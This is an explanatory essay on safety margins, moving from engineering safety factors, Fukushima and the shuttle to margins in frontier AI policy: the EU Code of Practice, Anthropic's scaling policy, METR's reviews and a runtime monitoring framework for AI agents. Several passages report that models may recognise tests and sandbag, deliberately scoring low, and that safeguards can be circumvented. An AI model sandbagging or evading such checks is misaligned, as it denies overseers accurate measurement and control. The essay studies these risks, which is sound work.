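Engineers have a similar dispute about design. Some want to multiply the expected load by a fixed factor and build for the result, while others want to calculate the probability of failure and make it small enough.

The argument against safety factors is that the same factor can correspond to very different levels of safety. Suppose two beams each have an average strength of 20 and an average load of 10, so both have a safety factor of two. Assume strength and load are independent and normally distributed. In the first beam, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the probability of failure is less than one in a trillion. In the second, the standard deviations are 4 for strength and 3 for load, and the probability of failure is 2.3%. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* concludes that the safety factor is a statistical distribution, the ratio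 of a variable strength to a variable load, and that no single value of it has engineering significance except as something like an average. It proposes replacing the safety factor with the probability of failure.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that probabilistic design and safety factors have different uses. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and judge how much a safety measure achieves. But in most applications, uncertainty prevents engineers from calculating an objective probability of failure, and safety factors are indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, had described safe design as partly a way to cope with such dangers.

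Suppose strength and load each have a standard deviation of only 0.5, and the average load is still 10. A beam with an average strength of 13 then fails about once in 90,000 times, which a designer might accept. But if a cause that nobody listed adds 5 to the load, that beam will almost certainly break, while one with a safety factor of two will carry the load with 5 to spare. For a bar in tension, whose strength is proportional to its cross-section, the stronger version needs 54% more steel. The designer pays for that steel in every bar, whether or not the extra load arrives, and in an aircraft the structure must also carry the added weight.

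The multiplier helps only if the unknown danger acts through the quantity it multiplies. Extra steel in a bridge's beams won't protect it if the river washes away its foundations. The result also depends on the estimate being multiplied. USC Today reports that Synolakis complained that TEPCO's 2010 safety assessment took 5.7 metres as the highest possible tsunami and included no safety factor. Doubling that figure to 11.4 metres would still have been too low, but tripling it to 17.1 would have been enough. Tripling the original 3.1 metres gives only 9.3. Nobody in 2010 could have derived the right multiplier from the estimate alone, and the trial calculation of 15 metres was better evidence than any multiplier.

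A probability can include dangers that nobody has identified, but estimating it requires a long record of similar surprises. The space shuttle's main engines had such a record, with about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen came in the first half of that time and three in the second, as engineers fixed the faults. Feynman guessed that at least one more surprise would come in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission runs each engine for about 500 seconds, so that is a chance of roughly 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting the known faults. NASA's management put the total at 1 in 100,000. The same kind of estimate wasn't possible for the sea off Fukushima, which had no such record.

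Shuttle management overlooked the failure record of earlier rockets (121 of nearly 2,900 had failed) and also misused a safety factor. The shuttle is therefore not a reason to drop probabilities.

In practice, engineers use both methods. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, writes that a Bayesian reliability analysis, which treats gaps in knowledge as probabilities, should in principle cover every uncertainty, but that structural engineers still supplement it with other methods, such as designing for robustness. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, regard safety factor rules as ways to reach a decision from incomplete data, not as standards for what makes a decision right. People use these rules partly for their simplicity and partly because they cannot or will not postpone the decision. On that view, a factor of two does not show that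 a beam is safe, and better data can justify a lower or higher factor.

### Measures beyond the margin

Engineers who doubt a bound can check it while the system runs. Take the earlier system, in which each deviation shrinks to 0.8 of its size per step, disturbances are assumed to be at most 0.1, and the limit is 0.5. If the deviation goes from 0.10 to 0.23, the disturbance was 0.23 − 0.08 = 0.15, so the bound is false. The margin is still 0.27, so a monitor that checked only the margin would not have detected a problem yet. If disturbances of 0.15 continue, the deviation will exceed the limit four steps later, which leaves time to slow down or stop the system. The erosion of the O-rings was a similar warning because it contradicted the design's assumptions while the seals still held.

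Monitoring cannot prove that a bound is right, because a larger disturbance may not have occurred yet. The monitor must also keep working during the disturbance it is meant to detect. At Fukushima, the loss of power disabled the instruments, and it took about 11 hours to establish that one reactor's cooling system was still running.

Several barriers give further protection, because the failure of one does not decide the outcome. Nuclear engineers call this defence in depth. At a nuclear plant, the levels range from reliable normal operation, through systems that correct faults and control accidents, to measures that limit a severe accident and protect the public outside. If three barriers fail independently, each once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million times. But if a flood disables all three one time in 1,000, the risk is about 1,000 times as high. This is why the IAEA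 stresses independence and diversity. The Fukushima flood hit the first three levels together. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators kept running. It was air-cooled, so it did not need the wrecked seawater pumps, and it stood in a separate building on higher ground. Its power also helped save the neighbouring reactor, but the other four could not use it because the plant's cables connected reactors only in pairs.

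Engineers can also design a system to fail gradually. When water overtops a dike, losses rise suddenly. Watertight compartments make losses rise in smaller steps, because a leak floods one room at a time. Globalized robust optimization similarly limits how fast a violation can grow once the data leave their normal range. Designers also choose what state equipment enters when it loses power, but the right choice depends on the accident. In the oldest Fukushima reactor, some valves closed automatically when they lost control power. Closed valves help seal off a reactor, but these also blocked a cooling system that could have run without pumps.

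Ways to recover matter most when the barriers have failed. The batteries were supposed to last eight hours, but outside power did not return to the first two reactors for nine days. Fire engines could pump water into a reactor only if its pressure was below 8 bar, and on the first evening the pressure in the oldest reactor was still near 70 bar. The plant had no provision for releasing the pressure after a complete loss of power.

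Testing a backup before it is needed also matters. *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, by the Japanese government's Investigation Committee, compares Fukushima Daiichi with its neighbour, Fukushima Daini, which the same tsunami hit. Staff at Daini generally checked that another way of injecting water worked before switching to it. At one Daiichi reactor, operators shut down the working system before a replacement was ready, and no water entered the reactor for more than six hours. Daini still had outside power, which made its task easier, but the committee judged Daiichi's response inappropriate even after allowing for that.

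Recovery plans also depend on assumptions. The government's emergency manual relied on a local response centre that could not function properly during the accident. The designated substitute was the city hall in Minamisoma, which was already full of people dealing with the earthquake.

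## How are safety margins used in rules for frontier AI?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Nobody has a formula for how dangerous such a model is, so regulators and developers rely on tests and judgement. Some of their rules add a margin for what the tests may miss. The most explicit of these rules is in a code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act.

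### The EU's requirement

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model carries if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The chairs who drafted that chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

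The margin appears in Commitment 4 of the official text by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. For each main type of systemic risk, a signatory has to define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and must take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in

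- the sources of risk, such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment",
- the assessments, such as tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, or the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and
- the safety and security measures, which someone may circumvent, deactivate or subvert.

A signatory may proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable by this test. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must first reduce them, and if necessary withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It must also give the EU's AI Office details of its margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Those conditions partly serve the purpose of an uncertainty set, which specifies the disturbances a plan is meant to withstand.

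The Code sets no number or unit for the margin, so two companies could both meet the requirement with very different margins. It also allows signatories to express a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". These words rank the levels of risk but don't specify how far apart they are, so a reader can't tell how much improvement would move a model from "moderate" to "critical".

### The buffer between tests

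Developers used margins to allow for what might change between tests. A model that passes one test may become dangerous before the next, because training continues and users find better ways to draw out its abilities. Early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks therefore spaced tests by growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. They also set warning levels below the level of capability considered dangerous.

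The basic theorem gives the distance needed between the warning level and the danger level. Let C be a model's capability on some scale and T the level at which that capability becomes dangerous, so the constraint is T − C ≥ 0. Suppose that T is 100, that tests understate C by at most 6 points, and that C rises by at most 5 points each time effective compute doubles. A developer who tests after every two doublings needs a measured margin of 6 + 5 × 2 = 16 points, so the warning level is 84. This is the earlier formula e + Lr, with e for test error, L for steepness and r for growth between tests. Testing after every doubling would raise the warning level to 89.

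The first two items in the Code correspond to Lr and e. The third needs its own term if the limit applies to risk after safeguards, because a safeguard can fail completely without any change in the model, and a bound on how steeply capability changes does not cover that. For example, the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses. The gap led Anthropic to raise its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk.

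Newer rules rely more on scheduled reviews. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, as the blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The EU Code lets signatories choose what triggers lighter tests, such as time, training compute or user access. Signatories must also update the full report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities haven't changed. A signatory must finish a new assessment before releasing any planned change that would materially undermine its justification.

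A fixed number of months limits growth only if growth per month is also limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed Anthropic's staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth that once took six months would take about three, or between two and 4.6 months across that range. In the example, a developer who kept the same schedule would have to allow 20 points for growth instead of 10 and lower the warning level from 84 to 74.

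The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But a buffer based on earlier expectations would probably have been too small. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Does capability jump?

The calculation also assumes that capability has no sudden jumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities and propensities with scale as a limitation of its argument.

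The record of recent models is ambiguous. thezvi writes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos, an Anthropic model, and otherwise steady progress. With internal models included, the data instead show faster progress. Release dates can make progress appear to jump because outsiders see only some of the models. In a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. A developer can test the versions in between, so its safety margin can be smaller than one based on public releases.

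Whether capability appears to jump also depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a dangerous task has 20 steps and a model must complete every step to succeed. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the model completes the task with probability p²⁰.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

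A developer who tracks only completed tasks sees a completion rate near zero and then a steep rise. If the limit is a 50% chance of completing the task, a model at 12% is closer than it looks, because it already succeeds at 90% of steps and would reach the limit at 96.6%. A useful margin is easier to set on the success rate per step, just as the constraint √x ≥ 0 was easier to work with when rewritten as x ≥ 0.

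Real tasks seldom divide so neatly, so a developer needs some other unit. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks and was used by METR to measure acceleration. However, a combined score can rise smoothly while one dangerous skill improves abruptly, and the limit applies to that skill. Another candidate is time. The EU Code already calls for signatories to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. A margin in months is easy to understand, like the hours of battery life in the nuclear stress tests, but it is only as reliable as the forecast of progress.

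### How far can tests underestimate a model?

Setting a buffer requires an upper limit on test error, and a test that has become too easy cannot provide one. If a model gets nearly every question right, its true ability could be anywhere above the level of the test. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research and development (R&D) had become too easy in this way.

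The same problem had already weakened Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. Most of the autonomy tests had become too easy, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes. In its summary of that review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D was very low, but it relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

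Models may also recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. In its August report, Anthropic warns that models may notice tests more often than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). Sandbagging is harder to allow for than random error because averaging repeated tests doesn't remove it.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being evaluated. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so awareness of a test does not always make a model look safer. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests still helped to compare models. But a margin requires knowing how far a model is from a limit, which even a correct ranking does not show.

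### METR's reviews of Anthropic's margin

In October 2026, three METR researchers examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

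If the risk is low because the model's capability is limited, the margin is T − C, and every improvement in the model reduces it. Good safeguards could keep the risk low for longer, but Jurkovic and colleagues did not find enough evidence to rely on them.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that the margin may have been small. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The threshold is meant to leave time for a response, so a model that crosses it is not necessarily dangerous. But METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered. If progress were twice as fast as before, that delay would equal more than seven months at the earlier pace.

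A warning level also protects people only if crossing it changes what the developer does. thezvi describes version 3 of Anthropic's policy as a plan that relies on flexibility and strong arguments, and that the company can change at any time. The critic Nathan Calvin says version 3 abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. According to thezvi, Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The EU Code is stricter because it forbids signatories from proceeding while a risk is unacceptable, but signatories propose the criteria and the margin themselves.

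### A margin for AI agents at work

Tests before release can't cover everything that an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as making payments, will do afterwards. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose monitoring margins while the agent runs. They set limits on how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from a reference pattern (safety), on differences between groups of people (fairness), and on a measure of instability (stability). Each margin is the unused fraction of its limit. If the drift is k and its limit is τ, the margin is (τ − k)/τ, so an agent at 80% of the limit has a margin of 0.2.

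| Constraint | Default margin | Share of the limit at which the warning zone starts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.3 | 70% |
| Fairness | 0.05 | 95% |
| Stability | 0.5 | 50% |

An agent is in the interior if all three margins exceed these values, and outside the viable region if any margin is zero or negative. Otherwise it is at the boundary. As with the minimum margin, the worst constraint determines the class, so an agent with a safety margin of 0.2 is at the boundary even if its other margins are close to 1.

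Marín and Chaudhary chose the three numbers rather than deriving them. They introduce the numbers as defaults and describe the margins as tuned for each constraint. To derive the 0.3, they would have to show that drift cannot grow by more than 30% of its limit before the system checks again and responds. The fairness margin of 0.05 would likewise have to cover the largest change in group differences between checks. The authors leave quantitative tests of the framework to later work.

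Their second measure, the viability index, is less cautious. It is a weighted average of the margins, with weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for fairness and 0.2 for stability. If the safety margin is −0.2 and the other two are 0.8 and 0.9, the index is −0.1 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.32, which is positive even though the agent has broken its safety limit. The framework also extends the index's recent trend to predict when it will reach zero. If the index is falling by 0.01 per step from 0.32, the prediction is 32 more steps. Marín and Chaudhary call this kind of estimate conservative because the index never reaches zero before the first violation. But that means it can overstate the time left, which is not cautious for a warning. They rely on the separate classification by worst constraint to catch such cases earlier.

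Actions can be dangerous even when all three margins remain positive. A single transfer of $4,800 may be normal, but five in a row to the same destination may be an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold. In the paper's worked example of such a fraud, the index stays in the interior, but a separate check on the sequence of transfers blocks the last one.

When a margin runs low, the automatic controller may only tighten its thresholds or stop the agent. Because it can always stop the agent, it always has a permitted action, like the filter with a backup controller. But stopping could itself cause harm, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records could leave them unusable.

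### Why keep a margin without a proof?

Even when no bound on the error has been proven, a margin covers any error smaller than itself, as the earthquake margins at Fukushima did. For AI, a margin can also give people time to prepare. Amodei says that Anthropic at first offered its Mythos-class models only to selected partners for cyberdefence, and that many companies secured their systems before such models became widely available. He estimates that Anthropic gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by doing this. He also says that its filters for biological risks miss very little but block many harmless requests, which frustrates biologists. This is a company's account of its own sacrifices, but it shows that a useful margin can have serious drawbacks.

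Stating the margin in numbers also lets a developer check its assumptions against later tests, even if the numbers are guesses. Suppose a developer allows 10 points for growth between tests and the next test shows a rise of 14. The developer learns that its assumption was wrong while the model may still be below the limit, and it can then test more often or lower the warning level. If it had promised only an "appropriate" margin, the same result would not have contradicted that promise.
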